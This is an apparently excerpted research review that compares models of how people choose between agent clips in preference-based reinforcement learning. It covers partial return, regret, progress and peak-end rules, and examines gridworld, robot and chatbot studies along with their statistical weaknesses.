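A new experiment could vary the depth of the brick. With three, four or five cells of brick, the first three moves across always make 2 more units of progress than the first three moves around, so the progress model predicts 88% support for the brick route at every depth. The regret of crossing rises from 1 to 2 to 3, so the regret model predicts that support will fall from 27% to 12% to 5%. Testing whether support falls as the strip gets deeper would be more informative than measuring a single percentage.

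Participants who forget the price of brick would complicate the result. Someone who believes that brick costs the same as white road would assign a regret of 0 to crossing it and 2 to going around, so they would choose the brick 88% of the time even while judging by regret. The experimenters could show the prices on the screen, or ask afterwards which complete route earns more.

Other pairs don't depend on anyone remembering the price of brick.

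| Pair | Progress favours | Regret favours | Partial return favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally short routes to the same cell, one with a coin | neither | the coin | the coin |
| A perfect finish from 3 moves away, or from 1 move away followed by two empty steps | the longer drive | neither | the shorter drive |

The second row is especially useful because each of the three models makes a different prediction. Knox and colleagues collected choices of this kind when they added clips with early endings to help the partial return model, so some of the evidence may already exist.

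Tasks that involve chance would also help distinguish progress from regret. If a van makes a poor decision to enter a tunnel with a random exit and happens to come out beside its destination, it has made a lot of progress, but the decision still has regret.

### Using progress instead of asking people

Robotics researchers have started to generate preferences from progress without waiting for such a test. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) replace human annotators with a formula. They compare a robot's camera images with a few expert demonstrations and score, at each step, how much of a demonstration the robot has completed in the right order. A segment's score is the robot's completion at the end of the segment minus its completion just before the segment began. They label the higher-scoring segment as preferred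 and discard pairs whose scores are too close.

They subtract the starting score because adding up completion scores can favour a robot that makes no progress. Suppose one robot moves from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of a task, while another stays at 0.8 for three steps. Their scores add up to 0.9 and 2.4, which favours the robot that stayed still. Subtracting the starting score from the final score gives 0.3 and 0, which favours the one that advanced. Segments D and E from earlier involve the same choice about whether to subtract a head start. In those segments, one van drives perfectly from 10 moves away to 7, and another wastes a move between 4 and 3.

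Luu and colleagues report that, on manipulation tasks, robots trained on these labels outperform robots trained by standard supervised fine-tuning. This result is evidence that progress is a useful training signal, but people might have labelled the same pairs differently.

*PrefO2O* (2026) describes robot clips with a simpler measure, the straight-line distance from the robot's hand to an object at the start minus that distance at the end. People might also judge clips by straight-line distance. A van that drives three cells into a dead end may look closer to its destination even though its remaining route is three moves longer. If each move has a reward of −1, the van's progress in moves is −3 and its regret is 6. People who judge distance at a glance would like this clip, so dead ends could show whether people consider the route. They could not show whether people use regret, because progress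 in moves and regret both count against the clip.

### Being near the goal at the end

An even simpler rule scores a clip only by how close the van ends up to the goal. When two clips start in the same cell, this rule and the progress rule give the same difference in score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always showed pairs with a shared start, so their data can't separate the two rules. Segments D and E can separate them, because D makes more progress but E ends nearer the goal.

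Assmus and colleagues, who introduced the training algorithm SP3O, also give weight to the end of a clip. Their preference model adds the reward within the clip to an estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps following its current policy. The regret model requires people to know the optimal policy. Assmus and colleagues argue that people may not know it but can extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching.

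Their supporting example compares an approaching agent with a retreating one. On the grid, the van might go from 5 moves away to 3 in one clip and from 3 to 5 in the other. The approaching van ends nearer, makes more progress and has less regret, so the example gives no reason to choose their model over either rival. For evidence about people, they cite the 2022 findings of Knox and colleagues. According to the abstract, their own experiments compare SP3O with other algorithms on simulated robots and in fine-tuning a language model, so they test the training method rather than how people choose.

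Extrapolation could also go further than it does in their formula, which assumes the same future policy for both clips and so would normally favour segment E, where the van is nearer. A viewer might instead expect each van to carry on as it has been driving. The van in E goes forward, back and forward again. If it repeats that pattern, it needs 7 more moves to cover the last 3 cells, the same number as the van in D. Both clips have a penalty of 3, so this viewer would rate them equally. An experiment could check this by asking people how long they expect each van to take.

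### The most striking moment and the last one

All the rules so far ignore the order of events within a clip, apart from where it starts and ends. Psychologists have found that order can matter when people look back on an experience. *PREFAB* (2026) describes the *peak-end rule*, that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and hardly by its average. It cites evidence that the rule affects how people label their own emotions afterwards. This makes the rule worth testing here, but it may not apply, because rating one's own feelings is quite different from comparing two vans.

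*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that people watching moving clips may give too much weight to later and more intense moments. The researchers looped the videos and set no time limit to reduce this effect. They also worried that people would respond to what an agent was about to do or nearly did, which is closer to the idea behind state values.

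People might score a clip by averaging its most extreme reward with its last one. On a plain road, every move earns −1, so any two unfinished clips tie. The rule therefore can't explain why someone would prefer the van heading for its destination, unless approaching the destination counts as a striking moment. In the brick pair, the worst and last moves both earn −2 on the brick and −1 on the white road, so the rule predicts that people will prefer going around, as the regret model does.

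A cleaner test would keep the events the same and change their order. Two vans could travel between the same two cells by different routes, each crossing one roadblock, one early and the other late. Partial return, expected return, regret and progress all predict an even split. People should prefer the early roadblock if they give more weight to the end of a clip, and the late one if they discount later rewards.

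Such effects seem less likely in the delivery study than in long videos, because its clips had only three moves and viewers had little time to forget the beginning.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of judgment, a person's decision to correct a robot. It considers two hypotheses about the moments before the correction. In the first, the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse until the person has seen enough deviation to intervene, which resembles regret building up over a clip. In the second, taken from the peak-end rule, the behaviour reaches a high point and then gets worse. The time of the high point is unknown, so the algorithm alternates between estimating it and refitting the values.

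Each hypothesis produces preferences between moments of a single run. Training a robot on each set of preferences might show which hypothesis is more useful for learning from corrections, but would give only indirect evidence about how people compare two separate clips.

### Human labels and unequal weights

Instead of choosing the important moments in advance, an algorithm can try to learn them from the labels. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, score a clip by a weighted sum:

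$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to moment $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, estimates both. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the model is the same as the partial return model.

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) had already used the idea that earlier events can change a reward. They assume that a person watching a clip builds up hidden information that affects how the person judges each later moment. Kim and colleagues used a version of that model, with equal weights for all moments, as one of their two baselines.

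They labelled between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves, which in most cases took no more than ten minutes. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them by the benchmarks' own measures. A score of 100 means expert performance on the mazes and the walking and hopping tasks, while scores for the robot arm are percentages of successful attempts.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history | Learned weights, with history |
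|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The improvement in the mazes is large, but it doesn't establish that the labellers gave some moments more weight than others. The last two columns differ in the type of neural network as well as in the weights. After fitting the model, Kim and colleagues dropped the weights and trained the agents on $\hat r_t$ alone. The model also performed strongly when a script produced the labels by adding up rewards equally. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history gives the agent a more helpful reward, which could explain some of the improvement regardless of how people choose.

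The learned weights are also hard to interpret because the predicted choice depends only on the product of weight and reward. A weight of 0.2 with a reward of 4 contributes as much as a weight of 0.4 with a reward of 2. The weights peak at events that seem plausible, such as a turn toward the goal or the robot flipping over, but these peaks don't directly measure what caught the viewer's attention.

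These results compare the trained agents, not how well each model predicted the labels. The closest thing to a test on the choices is a comparison with the script, which always picks the clip with the higher total benchmark reward, as the partial return model would without noise. Kim and colleagues found that the script's labels often differed from their own in all the tasks. In one maze example, the human label took into account the direction the robot was heading, but the script's label did not.

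This is further evidence against partial return, at least if the labellers had the benchmark's reward in mind. The example doesn't distinguish progress from regret, because a robot heading the right way would be preferred under both.

*SENIOR* (2025), a later method for choosing which clips to show people, still assumes that preferences depend on the total reward within a segment. Kim and colleagues promised to release their labels, which would allow a more direct comparison. Progress can be computed from the robot's position in the maze without a reward function, so researchers could fit a progress rule to some of the labels and compare its loss on the rest with the losses of the equal and unequal sums.

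## Pooled answers and individual people

The delivery study's comparisons of regret with partial return pool everyone's answers, as if one person had given them all. Suppose that regret and partial return favour opposite clips in every pair, and that 65% of the answers agree with regret. This could happen if every participant agreed with regret 65% of the time, or if 69% of participants agreed with it 90% of the time and the other 31%, who choose by partial return, agreed with it 10% of the time.

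Pooled losses can't distinguish these cases. In both, the regret model fits best when it predicts 65% on every pair, and the partial return model fits best when its scale shrinks until it predicts 50%. Their losses then differ by 0.046, almost exactly the gap in the delivery study. The real pairs were not all conflicts like these, but the example shows that the regret model could fit pooled choices clearly better even if a large minority of people chose by partial return.

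Knox and colleagues call the assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined "convenient-but-flawed". They are mainly concerned with whose interests the learned reward function would serve. Hatgis-Kessell similarly warns that people may not share one true reward function. The delivery game reduces this problem by teaching everyone the same reward, but people who agree about the reward can still choose differently.

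### Who stayed in the study

| | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the session | | 143 |
| Scored below 4.5 out of 7 on the comprehension test | 58 | 85 |
| Preferred hitting a sheep at least once | 35 | 50 |

Knox and colleagues admitted only US workers with a good record on Mechanical Turk, to get people who would pay attention and understand the training. They collected no demographic information and say they can't assess how well the participants represent any particular population.

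The comprehension test is well justified because every model's score depends on the taught reward, and the choices of someone who never learned that reward are a poor test of any model. But the results then describe only the third of participants who learned the game and stayed attentive. A company that collects comparisons from ordinary crowdworkers would also get answers from people like the other 93, and it couldn't screen them out the same way without already knowing the reward.

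The sheep rule is harder to judge because it removes people for their choices, which the models are supposed to explain. Knox and colleagues took a preference for a collision as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. That is reasonable, but a single such choice was enough to remove someone. A careful participant who misclicks 2% of the time and sees ten pairs where only one segment has a collision has an 18% chance of removal.

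Regret and partial return both predict that people will avoid the sheep, so the rule probably didn't affect which model fit better. It more likely made the remaining answers look more consistent, which improves the fit of both models.

It is also unclear who took this test. The published sorting rule for the original pairs seems to exclude every comparison between a van that hits a sheep and one that doesn't. If so, only people in the small second stage of data collection could have failed. That stage probably contributed 8 of the final 50 participants, so 35 of the 43 people in it would have failed an obvious question. It seems more likely that some of the original pairs did include a sheep.

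### What one person's answers reveal

A participant gave about 36 answers on average. With a gap of 0.047 per answer, the regret model makes a typical participant's answers

$$e^{36 \times 0.047} \approx 5$$

times as probable as the partial return model does. Someone who began by thinking the two models equally likely for this person would end up about 84% confident in regret. The same gap over all 1,812 answers gives the ratio of $10^{37}$ reported earlier.

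Luck also matters more with so few answers. Suppose everyone has a 65% chance of agreeing with regret on each pair, and compare a model that predicts 65% with one that predicts 50%. By chance, about 16% of people, or 8 out of 50, would agree with regret on 20 or fewer of the 36 pairs, and the 50% model would fit their answers better. Sorting participants by their better-fitting model would therefore produce a minority who seem to use partial return, even if nobody did.

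Reducing this error to 5% would take roughly 110 answers per person. Fewer answers would be needed if the models' predictions differed more on the chosen pairs. If the probability of choosing a clip is 80% under regret and 40% under partial return, ten answers from a person who follows regret typically produce a likelihood ratio of about 28 in favor of regret.

Pooling also affects what the reward-learning results mean for a single user. Knox and colleagues randomly divided the answers into ten sets of about 181, so each set mixed the choices of nearly all 50 people. The owner of a household robot would have to provide all 181 answers alone. If that owner chose by partial return, the regret algorithm could be the wrong one, because it would interpret the answers by a rule the owner doesn't follow.

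### Counting people instead of answers

Two answers from the same person are usually more alike than two answers from different people, so the second adds less information about people in general. Survey researchers estimate how many independent answers a dataset is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $m$ is the number per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Here an answer counts as 1 if it agrees with regret and 0 if it doesn't. With 36 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,812 answers are worth about 400 independent ones.

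In the opening example with two groups, the correlation is 0.6, so the answers carry only as much information as about 80 independent ones. The evidence is then roughly 34 people who use regret against 16 who use partial return. If the two rules were equally common in the population, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.5% of samples. This is decent evidence that regret is the more common rule, but it is far weaker than odds of $10^{37}$ to 1.

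The published tests pool answers from different people. Knox and colleagues calculated the correlation between choices and change in state value from individual choices and describe no adjustment for repeated answers by the same person. Their cross-validation also appears to split the data by answer rather than by person, so a model could be fitted to some of a participant's answers and tested on others. This probably matters little for models with one to three fitted parameters, but testing on people whose answers were not used for fitting would better show how well a model predicts a new person's choices.

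The same problem affects the later experiments, in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to shift people's choices toward a particular preference model. They randomly assigned people to conditions but ran their statistical tests on individual choices. The groups had 39 to 43 people in the experiments that displayed each clip's score, but only 9 or 10 in the experiments on training and question wording, where one unusual participant could noticeably change a group's average.

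Even with groups this small, researchers could run a test that treats each person as one observation. In the experiments on training and wording, the conditions used the same set of segment pairs, and a replacement for an excluded participant received that person's exact questions. If the question sets also match person by person across conditions, each trained participant has a counterpart in the control group. Researchers could then average each person's loss and test the ten differences between counterparts. The two-sided p-value could be as low as 0.002.

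Replacing participants who failed the comprehension and attention test creates a different risk. Participants took the test after making their choices, so a tiring condition could cause more of them to fail. The replacements would then make that group look more capable than the people originally assigned to it. Publishing the number of exclusions in each condition would help readers judge this risk.

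### Half the weight or half the people

Mixed groups could also explain why, in the delivery study's pooled fit, people gave the start state about half the weight that the regret model requires. Everyone may allow for half of a van's head start, or half of the people may allow for all of it, as the regret model predicts, while the other half ignore it, as the expected-return model predicts.

Segments D (a perfect drive) and E (one wasted move, but a head start worth 6) show how similar these explanations can look. The table divides all scores by 3, which is close to the fitted scale, and includes a second version of the pair with a head start worth 12. In that version, one van drives perfectly from 15 moves away to 12, and the other wastes a move going from 3 moves away to 2.

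| | Everyone counts half the head start | Half count it fully, half ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the perfect drive, head start of 6 | 42% | 43% |
| Choose the perfect drive, head start of 12 | 21% | 35% |
| Of 50 people judging ten pairs like D and E: | | |
| choose the perfect drive 0 to 2 times | 7 people | 16 people |
| choose it 3 to 6 times | 40 people | 20 people |
| choose it 7 to 10 times | 3 people | 14 people |

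Pooled choices between D and E don't distinguish between the explanations. A larger head start helps, because people who ignore it almost always choose the van that is nearly home, while people who count it fully still lean toward the better driving. Collecting ten answers from each person helps more, because it separates the two groups.

A third possibility is that each person sometimes notices the starting position and sometimes overlooks it. The pooled percentages would then match the last column, but most people would fall in the middle of the ten-pair count, much as they would if everyone counted half. An experiment therefore needs both large head starts and repeated answers from the same people.

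With existing data, the natural analysis is a mixture model. If a fraction $q_k$ of people use rule $k$, the probability of all of person $i$'s answers is

$$L_i = \sum_k q_k \prod_m P_k(y_{im})$$

where $P_k(y_{im})$ is the probability that rule $k$ gives to that person's answer number $m$. The formula multiplies the probabilities within each rule before adding across rules, so each person has to stick to one rule throughout. Reversing the order would let people switch rules from one answer to the next. Researchers could fit both versions, along with one in which everybody has the same half weight, and compare their predictions for answers they had held back.

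The analysis should also give each person their own scale. Otherwise, it might treat decisive people and hesitant people as using different rules.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use the same kind of calculation to sort users into groups by what they want from a robot. Their algorithm computes how well each group's reward model explains all of a user's labels, assigns the user to the best-fitting group, refits the reward models, and repeats. Each model also gives a little weight to the labels of users outside its group, so that the models of small groups don't overfit. Each label marks a single segment of simulated locomotion as "good" or "bad".

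This method assumes that all users judge a segment by its average reward. Two people with the same goal but different ways of choosing might therefore end up in different groups, each with its own reward function. To study how people choose in the delivery game, researchers would instead keep the taught reward fixed and let the rule for choosing differ between groups.

Neither Knox and colleagues' main comparisons nor Hatgis-Kessell's thesis on the same study breaks the results down by person. A reanalysis by person would depend on how the released data are organised. Knox and colleagues used the workers' IDs to match choices with test scores, then deleted the IDs. An anonymous number for each participant would be enough to group the answers, but without some way to group them, only the comparison of small and large head starts would be possible.

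### How hard it is to choose by regret

People may also differ in whether they can follow a rule they have been taught. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery map to choose by either partial return or regret, then asked them to apply the rule to a new game with a spaceship. Participants trained on partial return rated their focus during the study and their ability to follow the rule significantly higher than those trained on regret did.

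The regret training had no detectable effect on how closely people's choices in the new game fitted the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game tired people out. They also note that the control group's choices already fitted the model fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

The ratings are consistent with fatigue, but they could also mean that the calculation was too hard from the start. The order of the answers could help distinguish these explanations. If people got tired, their choices should fit the regret model less well toward the end of the session, whereas the fit should be poor throughout if they never mastered the calculation.

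These ratings make it less likely that untrained people were explicitly calculating regret. The ratings aren't evidence against regret as a description of those people's choices, because they didn't have to calculate anything.

With only ten people per group, the average could again combine opposite changes. A few participants may have learned to use regret and moved closer to it, while others gave up and moved away. Comparing each person's loss with their own rating would be a simple first check. If the people who felt able to follow the rule did follow it, better training might work, even though this training seemed to fail.

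## From gridworlds to robots and language models

The evidence for the regret model comes mainly from people who compared three-move clips of a van on a map they could see in full. Segments from robots and language models differ from these clips in several ways, and some of the differences would probably make the partial return model fit people's choices better.

### Longer clips

Partial return usually misses less in longer clips, because less of the trip lies outside them. Suppose two vans start in the same cell, 4 moves from the destination. The reward is −1 per move and 50 for the move that arrives. One van drives straight there, and the other backs up a cell first and arrives after 6 moves.

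| Length of both clips | Direct van's advantage in partial return | Direct van's advantage in regret | Partial return predicts | Regret predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 moves | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 moves | 51 | 2 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 5 moves | 52 | 2 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 6 moves or more | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

The percentages are for choosing the direct van, using unscaled scores. Once the clips cover both trips in full, the state values add nothing and the models agree. But they don't converge gradually. If the clips end when only one van has arrived, partial return gives a probability much further from 50% than regret does.

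Knox and colleagues varied clip length, from 1 to 20 moves, only with artificial choices, which each preference model generated for its own test. With noiseless choices, the regret model did better than the partial return model for clips of 1 to 3 moves and better or about equally well at 10, but no longer did better at 20. With noisy choices, the regret model generally did better, though partial return sometimes did marginally better.

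They also calculated Kendall's rank correlation between clip length and success. This correlation is 1 if success rises with every increase in length and averages 0 if the order is random.

| Average correlation with clip length | Noiseless choices | Noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Only the 0.25 was not statistically significant. Regret's improvement with noisy choices was not visible on Knox and colleagues' charts, so they concluded that it was small. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because partial return improved.

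The number of moves in a clip probably matters less than how much of the task they cover. The shortest route between opposite corners of the largest grid takes 23 moves, so a 20-move clip can include most of a trip. A simulated robot's task may last 1,000 steps, so a 20-step clip would show 2% of it. Regret could still fit people's choices better than partial return if the reward comes mainly at the end. If the robot earns reward at every step for running fast, even a short clip shows how fast it runs, and partial return misses little unless the robot is about to fall.

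A longer clip also gives people more to notice and remember. A viewer who overlooks a small mistake in the middle of 20 moves will make choices that fit the regret model less well, and one who loses track of the penalties will make choices that fit the partial return model less well. We can't tell from the artificial choices which error is more common.

Assmus and colleagues, whose preference model includes people's guesses about what the agent will earn after the clip, analyse a related trade-off. If people watch $N$ steps in total, cut into clips of $L$ steps, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating how good the agent's policy is will be at most

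$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest error in people's guesses about the future, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Longer clips mean fewer comparisons, which increases the first term, but they also reduce the weight on the error in those guesses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and reduces the weight on $\nu$ from 0.96 to 0.61. In simulations with a running robot, the best clip length rose with total viewing time, as the formula implies. But these simulations used what the robot later earned in the same run as the "guess", so they don't show how large $\nu$ is for people.

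### What the viewer can see and understand

Participants in the delivery study could see the destination, the sheep and every road. A short clip of a robot often doesn't show what comes next, so viewers have to guess. Wrong guesses would lower the accuracy of every model that uses optimal state values, but not of partial return. Partial return would then look better by comparison even if people were still thinking about the future.

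Researchers could check this by hiding the part of the delivery map beyond the clips from half of the participants. If those participants still favoured vans heading for the hidden destination, they might be relying on their memory of training. If they switched to adding up prices, the original result would depend heavily on participants seeing the whole map.

Expertise should matter in a similar way. Knox and colleagues list chess, go and soccer among activities where the reward stays constant until the end. Every clip from the middle of a chess game therefore has the same partial return, so the partial return model predicts an even split for every pair. Strong players would surely pick the better play more than half the time, though beginners might not.

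Chess looks promising for another human experiment. Players know what counts as winning, their ratings measure their skill, and chess programs can estimate the value of a position far better than most participants can. Researchers could find out how skilled players need to be before the regret model describes their choices well.

### More features and more chance

A more complicated reward function makes regret harder to compute, though regret doesn't necessarily describe people less accurately. The regret algorithm relies on a set of policies, which Knox and colleagues built by sampling from 531,441 possible combinations of the six delivery rewards. Twelve rewards would have about 282 billion combinations. They acknowledge that choosing a good set of policies may be difficult in complex tasks, and that having more features may require extra care to avoid overfitting.

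The features may be unknown for a robot that sees through a camera. One of their suggestions is to train a neural network under the partial return model and use its internal activations as features for the regret model.

Training methods that use neural networks often need a lower discount factor than the task's true one. This distorts regret more than the partial return of a short clip. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 50 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.3, so a mistake that makes the reward unreachable seems almost harmless. Knox and colleagues expect this weakness to be temporary. They also point out that early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, had to solve the whole task again after each change to the reward, and that researchers later found methods that need less computation. That is a reason to keep working on regret algorithms,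 but for now partial return has a large practical advantage.

Chance matters for describing people's choices as well as for computing regret. The van always moves as instructed, but a robot's wheels can slip. A viewer who chooses by regret has to judge the command and ignore the slip, even though the clip shows only one result. If viewers judge the result they see, change in expected return should fit their choices better, relative to regret, than it does with the van. Showing several runs of the same decision might help people judge the decision itself. Knox and colleagues note that Skalse and colleagues took a similar approach in a 2022 analysis of partial return, which assumed that people compare distributions over trajectories.

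### Scoring choices outside the grid

Participants in the gridworld experiments are taught a reward that someone else chose, such as the penalty for moving onto brick. The owner of a household robot has their own wishes and may be unable to put numbers on them. The robot case is realistic, but researchers can't compare the preference models directly without a known reward and the optimal values that follow from it.

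One could instead fit a reward function under each model to some of the choices and see which model better predicts the rest. With a flexible enough reward function, partial return could match regret's predictions, as on the van's grid. Restricting the features makes this harder, because a reward based only on road surface can't depend on whether a van is heading the right way. The comparison would then be more informative, provided the person cared only about road surface.

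Simulated robots offer a compromise, since their built-in rewards are known. Researchers could teach participants this reward, train the best agent they can, and use its average future reward to estimate the optimal values. If the agent isn't optimal, these estimates will be too low, and a clip in which a robot outperforms the agent could appear to have negative regret. These errors would affect how well the regret model fits people's choices, but not how well the partial return model does. Finding that the regret model fits better would therefore be fairly convincing, whereas a worse fit could be due to the agent's shortcomings.

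### Robot studies with human labels

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has a design close to the delivery study's. Its method tries to learn a person's reward function from few questions. It samples several reward functions that could explain the answers so far, plans a path for each, and selects the pair whose comparison should be most informative. It also alters the simulated surroundings, for example by changing the terrain of a road.

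Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people from a university campus for two tasks. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and was supposed to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot was supposed to avoid asphalt, and participants learned that grass was passable but might use more energy. The researchers represented these instructions as numerical weights so they could compare the learned reward with a known one.

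| Median correlation with the intended reward | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in varied surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Paths based on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED was significantly better in every comparison except the one with random paths on the table task. But all three methods assume that people choose by total reward, so the study compares ways of selecting questions and does not test that assumption.

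Reanalysing the answers to CRED's own delivery questions wouldn't help much in deciding between partial return and regret. CRED's planned routes all run from the same start to the same customer, and the two models make identical predictions for such complete trips. The random paths are more useful because they didn't have to reach the customer.

Suppose one random path delivers the food over 10 units of paved road, while another goes 3 units the wrong way on paved road and stops. Tung and colleagues' weights give −1 per unit of length, a further −0.1 per unit of paved road, and no reward for arriving. The totals are −11 and −3.3, so the wrong-way path is strongly preferred under partial return. But that robot still has 13 units to go, which would bring its total to −17.6. Its regret is therefore 6.6, and the direct delivery's is 0.

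Someone who knows that a customer is waiting will probably choose the completed delivery. An algorithm that assumes people choose by total reward has to treat that choice as an error or as evidence that longer paths are better. Some of the poor performance of random paths might therefore come from the preference model and not from uninformative questions. Checking this would take little work if the paths and answers were available, but with six questions for each of 25 people, there are at most 150 answers to use.

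In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to 350 comparisons in an off-road driving simulator. Each answer came with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They then trained one robot on the simulator's reward alone and another on that reward plus a learned human reward. The second robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the first.

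This suggests that the human answers were useful, but it gives little evidence about how people chose. Nayak and colleagues assume that people add up discounted rewards within a clip, and their list of features includes progress and distance to the goal. If each step earns reward for getting nearer to the goal, the sum over a clip is the total progress, apart from discounting. A model that formally uses partial return can therefore behave like the progress rule and, on open ground, like the regret model. Even if it predicted people's choices very well, that would not show that they ignore where a clip leads.

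The reasons people give for their choices could be more informative than the success rate. If people often said they chose a clip because of what the robot was about to do, that would count against a model based only on what happens within the clip. But people can tick only the reasons listed, so the experimenters would have to include this one.

Some studies with human users focus on the interface. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people sort robot clips into groups and compare whole groups at once. They report 69% higher returns than with ordinary pairs in a simulation study, and 87% more preferences collected in an evaluation with experts. These results concern how quickly people can supply answers and how useful the answers are. The study assumes that people choose by an internal estimate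 of return plus some noise.

The same distinction applies to methods built on regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which Assmus and colleagues cite as an alternative to the usual partial return model, trains a policy directly, assuming that people choose by regret. A policy that works well supports the training method, but evidence for the assumption has to come from people's choices. The human labels used to train the Preference Transformer, which often disagreed with a script that added up rewards, are closer to that kind of evidence than any robot's success rate.

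### Why single replies barely separate the models

When a company trains a chatbot from comparisons, a person typically sees two replies to the same conversation and picks one. The conversation so far is the state $s$, and each whole reply is one action, so the clips are one action long. Both models put a single score for each reply, $g(s,a)$, into the usual logistic formula. This score is the reply's reward under the partial return model and its optimal advantage under the regret model. The algorithm learns $g$ from the choices alone, so it learns the same $g$ under either model.

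Suppose a user asks a chatbot a vague question. The chatbot can guess what they mean, which earns a reward of 2 now and at most 3 later, or ask for clarification, which earns 0 now and at most 6 later. People who choose by partial return would pick the guess 88% of the time. People who choose by regret would pick the clarification 73% of the time, because its best possible total is higher by 1.

If 73% of people pick the clarification over the guess, one algorithm estimates that the clarification's reward is higher by 1, and the other estimates that its advantage is higher by 1. Both then train the chatbot to ask. If 88% pick the guess, both train it to guess. The rule people use to choose makes a real difference to the chatbot, but we can't identify that rule from the training data.

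Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that regret gives a more coherent explanation than reward of why the methods behind ChatGPT, Sparrow, Llama 2 and other systems work. These methods trained the model to maximise the score of each reply separately, as if no conversation followed, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the user will reply. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is already the best long-term policy, whatever the discount factor. However, the success of these methods isn't evidence that people choose by regret.

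A chatbot's reply is a single action, even though the chatbot generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that the user takes no part until the reply is complete. Comparing two finished replies therefore tests only that one action, not a long segment.

Teaching people a reward would make the models distinguishable in the vague-question example, but not if the conversation ended with the reply, because there would then be no later reward to tell the models apart. Since both replies start from the same conversation, comparing them can't distinguish regret from expected return unless chance affects the outcome.

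### Conversations and agent tasks

The choice between the partial return and regret models matters when a developer wants a reward function that can be summed over many turns. Knox and colleagues suggest that such a function might generalise better and would let a language model learn from long-term outcomes. Under partial return, comparisons of single replies provide no information about the right discount factor or the constant added to every turn. A small positive constant could then encourage a chatbot to prolong conversations, and a negative one to cut them short. The regret model avoids this ambiguity in principle, but it needs repeated estimates of optimal values, which are hard to obtain for a language model.

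Researchers could test the preference models directly on tasks in which a language model acts as an agent. Suppose the agent is repairing a program, with a reward of −1 per command and 10 when the program passes its tests. It starts 5 commands from a solution, so the starting state is worth 5. In one segment, the agent uses 3 commands to locate the fault and has 2 commands to go. In another, it uses 3 commands that delete a file it needs and has 7 to go.

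| | Locates the fault | Deletes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| End-state value | 8 | 3 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

Partial return predicts an even split, while regret predicts that people will choose the useful segment 99% of the time. Pairs that start at different stages of the repair could also show whether people take into account that one segment began closer to the finish. The judges would have to understand what the commands do, so different models might well fit the choices of programmers and non-programmers.

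The existing language-model experiments don't provide this test. Knox and colleagues' case for regret in dialogue relies on the delivery study, and the new experiments in their 2023 paper used artificial choices on gridworlds. Assmus and colleagues trained a language model on short segments by splitting its text into sentences and comparing them in pairs. A program that rates toxicity made the comparisons instead of people, and it labelled a sentence as preferred if its toxicity score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's. Each label depended only on the two sentences, so the experiment didn't even simulate a reader who thinks about where the text is heading.

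An experiment with people could begin with an artificial program-repair task that has only a few dozen states, so that researchers can calculate every optimal value exactly. Participants would learn the penalty for each command and the reward for a working program, then compare segments of several commands. The task would be small and fully specified, much like the delivery map, but people couldn't judge the usefulness of its actions at a glance, as they can with roads and distances.
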